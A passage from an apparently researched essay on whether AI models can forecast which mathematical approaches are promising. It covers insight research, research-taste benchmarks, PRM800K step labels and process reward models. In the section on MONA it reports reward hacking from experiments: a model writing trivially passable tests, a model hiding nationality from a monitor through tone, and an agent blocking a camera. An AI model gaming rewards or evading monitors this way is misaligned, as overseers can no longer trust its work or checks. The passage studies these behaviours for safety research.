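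These ratings are close to what a label for promise should measure, because they concern a particular solver's chances from a particular point. A flat rating isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who spends three minutes imagining the rope cut across the middle is right to feel no closer, since that approach leads nowhere. But people did not foresee that they were about to abandon it for one that worked. An earlier paper by Metcalfe, *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (1986), gives stronger evidence against trusting intuition. It found that people who felt they were getting steadily warmer on an insight problem were more likely to be about to give a wrong answer.

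The volunteers weren't mathematicians, and experts may have better premonitions. The closest evidence on experts comes from the blackboard research that Scientific American reported. In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights* (2025), Shadab Tabatabaeian, Tyler Marghetis and colleagues analysed video of mathematicians working on proofs and tracked how their attention moved between pieces of writing on the board. These movements became harder to predict from earlier ones in the minutes before a mathematician voiced a sudden insight.

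So an observer with a camera might notice that a change is coming, but the mathematicians themselves may have had as little sense of getting closer as Metcalfe and Wiebe's volunteers did. The signal also doesn't identify a good approach, because it precedes a new idea, and new ideas in mathematics are often wrong.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, described when to trust it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without being able to explain them, while Kahneman was better known for work on confident people who judge badly. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the cues an expert notices to predict particular outcomes, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Long-term political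 forecasting meets neither condition. Whether or not the conditions are met, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

Competition mathematics meets these conditions fairly well. Problem setters design each problem to have a solution of reasonable length, the same ideas recur, and contestants find out within hours whether an approach worked. Hunches about such problems should therefore become reliable with practice.

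Research meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions much less well. Feedback can take years, and when an approach fails it may be unclear whether the idea was bad or the mathematician lacked one lemma. Feedback is also lopsided, because a mathematician who sticks with an approach eventually learns something about whether it works, while one who drops it usually never finds out. Experience should therefore correct stubbornness better than it corrects giving up too soon. Some forecasts can be checked quickly, such as whether a conjectured lemma will hold in the first few examples, so mathematicians may predict the next hour of work much better than the next year. All of this is an inference from the conditions, which Kahneman and Klein did not test on mathematicians.

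### What thinking aloud leaves out

An expert with good hunches may still be unable to convey them to others. Much of the research on how mathematicians choose approaches relies on thinking aloud, in which people say whatever comes to mind as they work. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 640 people playing the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

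A program told players to speak whenever they went quiet, but the researchers still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recording contained nothing relevant to the task. Only 9% of the remaining attempts included a stated subgoal, such as asking whether one can make 12, and 58% of the players never stated one. A player who says "eight over eight is one" may have seen that she needs a 6 to go with the 4, or may be trying things at random, and the transcript would be the same either way.

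Speaking didn't seem to distort the thinking much. Players who thought aloud took about 125 seconds on average, against 118 for those who worked silently, and solved 49% of the problems against 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same problems were hard for both groups. A more serious problem is that people leave some of their thoughts unspoken. The mathematician whom Savic recorded falling silent for 13 seconds presumably considered something and rejected it. Approaches that experts reject this quickly are among those a learner would most want to hear about.

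Experts can also report doing things they don't do. Mathematicians have said that they read a proof partly by "zooming out", looking over its main steps before going into detail. As van Bommel recounts, Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking showed neither mathematicians nor undergraduates doing this. Other researchers have disputed their analysis, and people may read an argument in an experiment differently from a paper in their own field. But a mathematician's account of her own method isn't enough to establish what she does.

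A model that imitates transcripts can therefore learn what experts say and which approaches they try, with little sign of what they ruled out or why. Models may learn more about experts' judgement from their decisions than from their explanations. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, say that editors and funders judge every day which untested ideas deserve pursuit, but that nobody has managed to articulate how. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at sorting management research pitches by quality. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both those eleven and human experts, without anyone having to explain the decisions. However, they learned to predict what journals publish, which may differ from which studies would work.

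### Models as judges of interest

Whether a result is interesting is easier to study, because mathematicians leave records of what they single out. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs, and three such records: theorems that contributors list as a file's main results, theorems on curated lists such as a well-known list of 100, and named theorems such as Fermat's little theorem. These three groups of theorems overlap very little.

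Gangloff then tried to predict each record from measurable features. Some describe the statement, such as its length, and others describe the proof, such as its size, how many layers of earlier results it rests on, and how many areas of mathematics it draws from. For comparison, a language model rated how significant working mathematicians would find each theorem. The numbers below are the probability that a method ranks a theorem people singled out above one they didn't, within the same area of mathematics. Guessing would score 0.5.

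| Method of ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Height of the tower of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Model judge reading the statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Those features plus the model judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

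When the judge could also read the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and outperformed them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on curated lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. The judges were 2024 models, so current ones may do better.

Mathematicians also agree more than expected about what is interesting. Using a single set of feature weights for all records kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance accuracy achieved by fitting weights to each record separately. These features revealed no difference in taste between algebraists and probabilists, and only small differences between individual authors.

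This is good evidence that a model can learn what mathematicians find interesting, but not that it can judge which approaches are promising. Gangloff's features are available before anyone has used a theorem, but only after someone has proved it, and much of their information comes from the proof. A mathematician choosing an approach doesn't yet have a finished proof to measure.

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge problems before solving them. They had 63 crowdworkers with some college mathematics think about each contest problem for at least a minute, then rate how interesting and how difficult it was. They also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The average interest ratings from each of twelve models predicted between 48% and 78% of the variation in the crowdworkers' averages. Ratings from one half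 of the crowdworkers predicted 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, there were only 18 problems, and including one as dull as "What is 28 + 13?" makes agreement easier.

Individual ratings were less alike. People's ratings of a problem varied much more than most models' did, and the reasons people chose for finding problems interesting only weakly matched the models' reasons. The reasoning models also nearly equated interest with difficulty, which people did not.

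Mishra and colleagues compared the models' difficulty ratings with people's, which shows whether they agree but not whether either was right. The ratings could have tested foresight, since a problem's difficulty for someone amounts to that person's chance of solving it. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) includes mathematics among its six fields and tests whether models can judge how innovative papers are. Its scores come from publication data about finished work, so it also measures interest.

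### Models as judges of research directions

Two recent tests of how well models choose between research directions come closer to asking which approach will succeed. Neither is about mathematics.

For *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers. One pair concerns a project that trained an AI system to answer questions by searching biomedical papers. The next step could be to give the system tools for following citations and checking the reliability of sources, or to let human experts approve and redirect the system's decisions. The first option was the original paper's own recommendation, and the second came from a similar paper.

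Each model saw every pair in both orders and scored a match only if it chose the authors' direction both times, so guessing would score 25%. Eight models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. They chose the other direction both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their choice depended on the order. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of their answers, but they saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%.

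Trehan and Chopra rightly don't treat the authors' choice as correct. A program that always picked the direction worded more like the original paper would have matched the authors' choice in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the models did, without assessing whether either direction would work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgements of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to a question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident after the discussion.

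Models agreed with the researcher's preference between about 41% and 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best and was the only one above chance, though narrowly. The estimate for human experts is 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests doesn't seem to make a model good at this task.

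The human figure is inflated because the selection kept pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before the discussions, counting preferences at every level of confidence, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their own discussion only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences after discussion, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the models had not been able to discuss anything. One of the authors replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked it over.

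Nobody carried out the proposals, so even the 77% figure measures only agreement. Two related benchmarks have the same limitation. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether 1,099 machine-learning proposals are viable and compares their answers with the soundness scores that conference reviewers gave the resulting papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models anticipate the directions that a research community later takes. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI thought that AI proposals with no human counterpart were less likely to succeed than human papers with no AI counterpart. This is evidence against the idea that models merely have different preferences, but it still relies on opinions about what would work.

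Models look much better when they are judged by results. P-Zero Research built *TasteVal* (2026) to measure how well a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem. A separate AI agent writes the code, so the model's coding ability doesn't affect the comparison. The score depends on how much compute the experiments use before matching the best human expert's result on that task. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

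In *TasteVal*, a model sees the outcome of each experiment before it chooses the next. It can start with a poor idea and still do well if it drops the idea quickly, much like Schoenfeld's students after his course. *TasteVal* therefore tests control more than forecasting. It also gives reason for caution about *TASTE*, where a model with sound but unpopular judgement would score badly.

### Rewarding a forecast

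A judge with weak foresight helps little in choosing a single approach. In a made-up example, one approach would succeed 20% of the time and another 5%. Picking at random gives a 12.5% chance of success. A judge who identifies the better approach 60% of the time raises this to 14%, and a perfect judge raises it to 20%. Trying both takes twice the work but gives a 24% chance that at least one succeeds, if the attempts are independent.

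A small edge could be more useful in training, because random errors in the scores would tend to cancel over many examples. But the errors in *TASTE* were partly systematic. Baig and colleagues found that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much credit for how directly each one responded to it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 affected pairs. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by echoing the question, without proposing anything more likely to work. The same risk exists whenever a policy is trained on an overseer's predictions of what will work and the overseer has similar biases.

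Human labellers can probably give useful scores for promise on routine problems, where people can feel a solution getting closer. On problems that need a new idea, the steps just before the breakthrough may look hopeless to a careful labeller, and a wrong approach may look increasingly good. If labellers saw a finished solution first, they would score the steps that led to it highly, but they would be recording which approach had worked, and might undervalue others that would also have worked.

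Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest a better arrangement, in which labellers forecast whether a particular model will finish from a given point and then find out whether it did. Petrov and colleagues already run similar tests, but without the forecasts. They collect the techniques that people have used on a problem, instruct a model to use one of them, and check whether it reaches a correct solution that way. They use the results to compare how well models follow such requests, but anyone who had guessed the outcomes beforehand could also learn how good their guesses were. The guesses might add little, however. In Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiment, other people's success rates predicted whether a solver would succeed better than the solver's own intuition did, and finding a success rate only requires letting many solvers try.

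## What human step labels record

Lightman and colleagues asked their labellers to judge both whether each step was true and whether it was worth taking. A model would have to learn the second judgement to choose approaches well. The team released the labels in 2023 as a dataset called PRM800K, which researchers still use to build reward models and tests. But much of what the labellers recorded about a step's worth is lost by the time a PRM scores the step.

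### Great, Okay and Bad

Labellers rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. The dataset stores these ratings as +1, 0 and −1, and the researchers call them positive, neutral and negative. A Great step had to be correct and fit the steps before it. A labeller also had to be able to verify it in about 30 seconds, using a calculator or a quick search for a theorem if necessary, but not pen and paper. Finally, it had to be insightful, meaning that a smart person might reasonably try it while solving the problem.

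A step could count as insightful even if it later proved to be the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious. OpenAI told labellers that it wanted the model to learn how to recover when an attempt fails, which is close to what Schoenfeld's students seem to have learned. A Great rating therefore records whether an attempt was reasonable, not whether it raised the chance of finishing. Many labellers would probably rate both openings to the tan 100° + 4 sin 100° problem Great, since a smart person might well try either.

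The paper by Lightman and colleagues defines a positive step differently from the labelling instructions, as one that is sound and also "progresses towards the solution". A reasonable attempt that leads nowhere counts as positive under the instructions but not under this definition. Labellers followed the instructions, so a PRM trained on their ratings learns mostly what looks reasonable to try.

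Labellers rated a step Okay if it was true and suitable but added nothing, such as one that repeated a fact or remarked that the problem was hard. They also used Okay for stalling. For example, a model asked for the last digit of 2^10000 might start listing powers of 2, whose last digits run 2, 4, 8, 6, 2, 4, 8, 6. The digits repeat every four powers, and 10,000 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 6. The first few powers are rated Great because they help the solver see the pattern. Listing more only delays using it, and OpenAI told labellers to switch to Okay somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10.

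All of these lines are correct, so the rating here depends on how promising each one is. Once the pattern is visible, computing another power hardly improves the solver's chances of solving the problem. The labeller also has to decide when the solver should have moved on, which is a judgement about control, or how the solver manages the work.

The "bad" label covered false steps and some that were merely unwise. Labellers gave it to steps that proposed something unreasonable for the problem, went in circles or led to an obvious dead end. A PRM can therefore learn from PRM800K to avoid some hopeless approaches, but only those that labellers could recognise as hopeless right away. Labellers might often have accepted the approaches that Schoenfeld's students clung to, because the trouble with those approaches became clear only after several minutes.

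A step was also rated Bad if it was too hard to verify, so a bold jump that took five minutes to check got the same rating as an arithmetic mistake. This rule makes labelling cheaper and encourages solutions that people can follow, but it favours small, well-explained steps whether or not they help solve the problem.

### A good plan rated 0

OpenAI published one annotated solution to show what the data look like. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The reference solution factors both numbers into primes. Since 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains more than six 2s but only four 5s, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴, or 40,000.

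The model began by restating the question, and the labeller rated this 0. It then proposed to factor both numbers into primes and look for the primes they share, as the reference solution does. The labeller also rated this 0. Next, the model wrote that 200,000 equals 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is actually 320,000, and the labeller rated this −1.

The second 0 is defensible. The plan is the standard one for this kind of problem, and OpenAI let labellers choose between Great and Okay when a step guides the solution only slightly. But it had reserved Okay for remarks that set no direction, and this line sets one. The labeller also had less information than a reader of the published example. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the final answers but withheld the reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one path, so the labeller had to predict where the plan would lead.

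This is a single example, and other labellers may have been more generous. To check quality, the team's researchers marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, then checked that labellers did so. This wouldn't have revealed differences in generosity, so the boundary between Great and Okay may be much less consistent than the boundary between either of them and Bad.

### From three ratings to one score

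More information about promise is lost because labellers stopped at the first Bad step in the project's second phase, which produced about 95% of the data. The team also chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached a correct answer, so labellers mostly rated the early steps of failed attempts. If a model made a mistake while pursuing a poor approach, then noticed that the approach was poor and started again, the ratings ended before it turned back. This rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's wish to teach recovery.

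The trained PRM estimates how likely each step is to be positive, neutral or negative. To get a single score for each step, the researchers counted neutral as positive, so the score is roughly the probability that a labeller would not have called the step Bad. This does no harm for the plan to factor both numbers, because it treats a sensible plan the same as a Great step. For 2^10000, however, it removes the distinction between writing down the fourth power and writing down the fortieth.

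Lightman and colleagues tested whether the choice mattered by comparing four ways of scoring a solution. For each of 500 problems, they used the PRM to pick one of up to 1,860 solutions. The percentages are the share of problems where the chosen solution had the right answer.

| Neutral steps count as | Product of the step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

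When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, counting neutral steps as positive rather than negative raises the number of problems solved by four out of 500, or 0.8 points. Even if the two rules had disagreed on only those four problems, all four would come out better under the same rule one time in eight by chance alone. When the score is the lowest step score, counting neutral steps as negative does better by one problem. So there is no good evidence that either rule selects better solutions.

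The neutral ratings may still contain useful information about promise. The PRM was choosing among finished solutions, whose approaches had already worked or failed. Counting neutral steps as negative is also crude, because one harmless restatement of the question can lower a good solution's score as much as an error. A better test would give the PRM pairs of unfinished solutions and check whether the policy more often completes the one with fewer neutral steps.

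### What ten extra steps cost

Multiplying the step scores also penalises solutions that change direction. Suppose a PRM gives every correct step a score of 0.97. A correct 20-step solution then scores 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. A solution that spends ten correct steps on an approach, abandons it and then solves the problem in the same 20 steps scores 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40. Ranking it below the first solution may not matter, since both are right. But it also ranks below a 20-step solution in which 19 steps score 0.97 and one doubtful step scores 0.75, for a total of about 0.42. If the doubtful step is false, the PRM has ranked a wrong solution above a right one because the right one included ten abandoned steps.

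The product is a sound estimate of the chance that every line is correct if the scores are accurate and the risks independent. But the answer doesn't depend on the lines of an abandoned approach, so an error there wouldn't affect it. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. Taking the lowest step score instead removes the penalty, since both solutions would then score 0.97, but like the product, it doesn't reward a solver for recognising that an approach wasn't working.

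The bias was probably mild in 2023 because the policy rarely digressed. The researchers had trained it to write solutions in short lines, using examples that reached the right answer. Later reasoning models write long traces with attempts, doubts and backtracking. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people with postgraduate degrees annotate 1,236 such traces in mathematics, programming and other subjects. On average, the annotators judged that 27% of the sections did not help reach the answer. The researchers had looked for traces likely to contain errors, so the usual proportion may be lower. Even so, multiplying step scores would heavily penalise traces like these.

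### Approved steps that went nowhere

The project's first phase was a small natural experiment in having people approve every step. The model proposed several candidates for each next step, and labellers rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. When every candidate was negative, labellers could write a step of their own.

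This resembles a search with a person in place of the PRM. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". Other solutions needed constant correction. The team dropped the method after about 40,000 labels and switched to rating solutions the model had already completed.

About 85% of the solutions from this phase still ended correctly, so stalling seems to have wasted labellers' time more often than it prevented a correct answer. Labellers may also have rescued some attempts by writing steps themselves. But this phase shows that approving each line doesn't ensure progress, even when labellers have a separate rating for steps that add nothing. A program that counts neutral steps as positive would not detect the stalling.

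### What the labels achieved in 2023

The labels were very useful for checking finished work. Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among the 1,860 solutions. Using the PRM gave the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, using an ORM on 72.4%, and taking the most common answer on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, more samples made the ORM slightly less accurate, because the search turned up wrong solutions that it scored highly, while the PRM's accuracy stayed about the same.

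The main comparison wasn't fair to either model, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions and the ORM had about ten times as many. So the team ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers and training every reward model on the same solutions. Step labels again gave better results than labels for the final answer or labels for whether the whole solution was sound. The PRM also did better on 234 questions from recent science, calculus and competition exams, scoring 72.9% against the ORM's 63.8%.

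These figures come from tests on MATH, a set of school competition problems that was still difficult for AI systems at the time. By 2025, several systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The results also don't show what a policy would learn from the PRM's scores, since the team never trained one on them.

Even as a checker, the PRM missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The policy counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and the PRM accepted this plausible count. The correct count is ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received and he can return either.

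### What PRM benchmarks measure

Researchers have since built many tests for mistakes of this kind. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. A model must identify the earliest step that contains an error, or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without, so a model that marks every solution correct gets zero.

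The benchmark counts a detour made of true statements as faultless, however long it is. A PRM that measured promise perfectly would lose points because it would give a fairly high score to a false step from which the policy usually recovers, and the benchmark would count that as a missed error. This may be part of the reason why PRMs trained on success rates from sampled continuations did poorly, though the researchers also blame solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A PRM that they trained on PRM800K scored 56.5, against 31.5 for the best known of the others. Its training labels also counted neutral ratings as positive.

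The annotators' difficulties suggest that checking steps and judging approaches are less separate than their definitions imply. They had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors in existing solutions, but they hesitated when they weren't sure what the correct approach was, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers then gave them the reference solutions, but still had to discard about 30% of the cases because too few annotators agreed. OpenAI's labellers had worked without reference solutions, on somewhat easier problems.

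*PRMBench* (Song, Su et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring progress. It uses correct solutions from PRM800K that GPT-4o altered, for instance by adding a contradiction or leaving out a necessary condition. One of its nine categories tests whether a model detects redundant steps, which are true but contribute nothing. Human evaluators scored 80.2 in this category, while open-source PRMs averaged 50.5 and random guessing would score about 50.

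So PRMs that had learned something about errors had learned almost nothing about redundancy, as one would expect if their training treated Okay steps as good. But noticing redundancy is much easier than judging an approach. A redundant sentence adds nothing for any reader, whereas a failed approach that takes up ten lines may have been sensible to try, and may even have shown the solver what to do next.

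Song and colleagues also found that a PRM's score on their benchmark hardly predicted how well it chose among eight finished solutions. The PRMs all averaged between about 73% and 75% at choosing, so there was little difference to predict. Still, the finding supports Yang and colleagues' point that telling right answers from wrong ones and finding errors in a process are separate abilities that need separate tests.

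Newer benchmarks have mostly made the errors harder to find or sorted them more finely. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) divides 2,995 cases into six patterns of reasoning and 20 types of error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians check proofs and answers that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. A PRM that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker models usually failed by accepting nearly every step. The mathematicians again labelled steps only as correct or incorrect, and they counted any step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect.

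When benchmark data do include ratings of a step's worth, the scoring tends to leave them out. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* excludes neutral labels from its results on VisualProcessBench, a test with images. He et al. had annotators mark where each trace changed strategy and whether each section was useful, which is very nearly a record of control. They used these marks to describe how models reason, but tested PRMs only on finding the sections with errors. Someone could use the same data to test whether a PRM can tell, from the trace so far, that a new strategy will be useful.

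Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, argue that ordinary PRMs wrongly mark exploratory steps as errors because they rate each step without the steps that follow. Their model also uses the rest of the solution. In their analysis, a PRM put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. They attribute the drop largely to detours that the PRM no longer penalised. The larger of their two models scores 69.5 on redundancy in PRMBench, far above the earlier PRMs.

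This is hindsight, which a solver doesn't have when choosing an approach. When the researchers use their model to guide a search, they must first have the policy finish a solution from every candidate step so that the model has something to evaluate. That can show which attempts worked, but it doesn't enable a model to tell which will work before trying them.

### Approving a step for its expected usefulness

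Another option is to ask an overseer for the forecast itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a way to make AI systems safer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this action + expected rewards for later actions

With MONA, it maximises

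reward for this action + the overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In effect, the overseer forecasts the step's advantage. OpenAI's labellers didn't have to make this forecast, since they could rate a reasonable attempt Great without predicting that it would work. The model can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose usefulness the overseer can see.

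MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step. Feedback on each step isn't enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards and so can reinforce an early step for making later rewards easier to get. In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on proper held-back tests. With MONA, the model received the same two rewards, but the reward for the code no longer influenced how it wrote tests. The model then wrote better code, although it earned less reward.

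In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

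These experiments show that the method can remove the incentive to set up a later reward, but they show much less about foresight. Neither involved mathematics or a human overseer, and each had only two steps. The approval came from automatic ratings, which Farquhar and colleagues deliberately limited to narrow questions such as whether a test was correct.

The researchers varied the quality of the overseer's foresight only in a third experiment, a toy world in which an agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera monitors it. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then collecting a reward for each box. The overseer's approval started as a perfect forecast, and the researchers added random noise to it. With more noise, an agent that considered only its next action did the job less reliably. Letting it look further ahead restored its performance, but looking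 too far ahead led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate amount of lookahead worked well. This is encouraging, but random noise is less harmful than the errors of real judges, which tend to be biased in the same direction.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove two results about what approval can achieve. If the overseer's forecast equals the true future reward under the best possible policy, MONA produces an optimal policy. If the forecast instead describes how well a less capable expert would do from that point, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. The second result allows the policy to surpass the overseer, because choosing the best next step is easier than playing out the whole solution. But the gain is only one step of improvement over the expert, and it depends on an accurate forecast of the expert's success.

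MONA makes it harder for a system to learn good steps whose use the overseer can't foresee. The researchers' example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Such a move would have been difficult or impossible for a system trained with MONA to learn. There are simpler examples in mathematics. To factor x⁴ + 4, one can rewrite it as (x² + 2)² − 4x², which looks like a step backwards but is a difference of two squares, and so factors into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) on the next line. An overseer who doesn't foresee that factorisation would have no reason to approve the first step.

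The model could explain the step before the overseer rates it. In this case, the explanation would be short and easy to check, but in research it often won't be. Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also make it easier to hack the reward within a single step. A model that earns approval for steps that seem promising has an incentive to argue persuasively for them, even if it has judged them poorly. Farquhar and colleagues propose giving the overseer more help, from prediction markets to whole research projects devoted to rating a single action. That may improve the forecasts, but it would be too expensive for 800,000 labels.

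Instead of relying on a forecast, researchers could let a model continue from the step and measure how it does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of measurement in the loan experiment, using a fixed copy of the model to make the decision. The summaries again began to signal nationality, because the copy responded to their tone and the resulting decisions earned more approval. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and never on what actually happens. The argument is strong for AI systems that act in the world, but a mathematics problem offers less to tamper with, since no summary can change the answer key. Even so, a measurement based only on the answer would give full credit to solutions with faulty reasoning. In ProcessBench, annotators found a faulty step in 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer to the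 hardest problems.

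## Estimating a step's promise from sampled continuations

Researchers can estimate a step's promise by stopping a solution after that step, having a model finish it several times, and counting how many continuations reach the known answer. The method requires an answer key and a lot of computing, but no human labels. It also comes closer than human ratings to showing whether a solution is making progress.

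### Counting successes

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, the researchers gave a model the problem and the solution so far, and had it write eight endings. They considered two labels for the step. The soft label is the fraction of endings that reach the right answer, so three successes in eight give 0.375. The hard label is 1 if any ending succeeds and 0 if they all fail.

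Only the soft label estimates promise. The hard label gives a step that leads to the right answer once in eight tries the same score as one that leads there every time. It is closer to a test of correctness, since a model usually can't get from a false step to the right answer. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these were simpler to implement, and found that soft labels made little difference to how well a PRM picked solutions.

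Wang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgements of 160 steps from primary-school problems. With four endings per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More endings made them less accurate, because a model with enough tries sometimes reaches the right answer from a false step. The labels were also much worse when the model writing the endings had not trained on the questions, so they suggest training it on them first. That may help the model expose errors, but a solver who already knows how a problem turns out will probably succeed whether the choice of approach was good or poor.

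When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, a process reward model raised one model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. An outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%, so scoring each step added 1.7 points.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a more efficient labelling method that looks for the first error in a wrong solution by repeatedly halving the section it searches. The program samples several endings from the midpoint. If any ending reaches the correct answer, the program treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. A 32-step solution takes about five rounds instead of 32. The team collected more than 1.5 million labels this way.

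In one example from their paper, the success rate is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7. The search correctly stops at step 7. But the rate doubles between steps 4 and 6, which suggests that the solver had found something useful. A label that records only whether any continuation succeeded doesn't show this increase.

### Progress as a change in value

Reinforcement learning researchers write Q for value and A for advantage, which is the value after a step minus the value before it. Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time from a certain point, and a useful substitution raises this to 55%. A valid but unhelpful rewriting, such as listing the same terms in another order, would leave it at 20%.

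| Step | Correct? | Q before | Q after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful substitution | Yes | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Idle rewriting | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A correctness label treats the two steps alike. A hard label from eight continuations usually does too, because a policy with a 20% chance of success succeeds at least once in eight tries 83% of the time. Value on its own can also mislead. If the idle rewriting comes straight after the substitution, its Q is 0.55 only because of the substitution, and its advantage is still zero.

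Beam search can therefore keep the wrong candidates when it ranks them by value. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers a strong partial solution's chance of success by 0.05, while another raises a weaker one's by 0.20. The first solution still has the higher value, so a search that keeps only the highest values retains it and discards the step that helped.

Advantage is closer than correctness to what mathematicians mean by progress. When a mathematician says that an idea has got her somewhere, she means that she is more likely to finish than she was before, and many valid lines don't have that effect. Advantage also applies to moves that are neither true nor false, such as a decision to go back. Suppose that a true but unhelpful identity lowers the policy's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.05. If the policy then returns to the earlier expression and its chance rises back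 to 0.20, the decision to go back has an advantage of 0.15. In principle, training on advantages could therefore reward dropping an approach that isn't working, which Schoenfeld's students seem to have learned to do.

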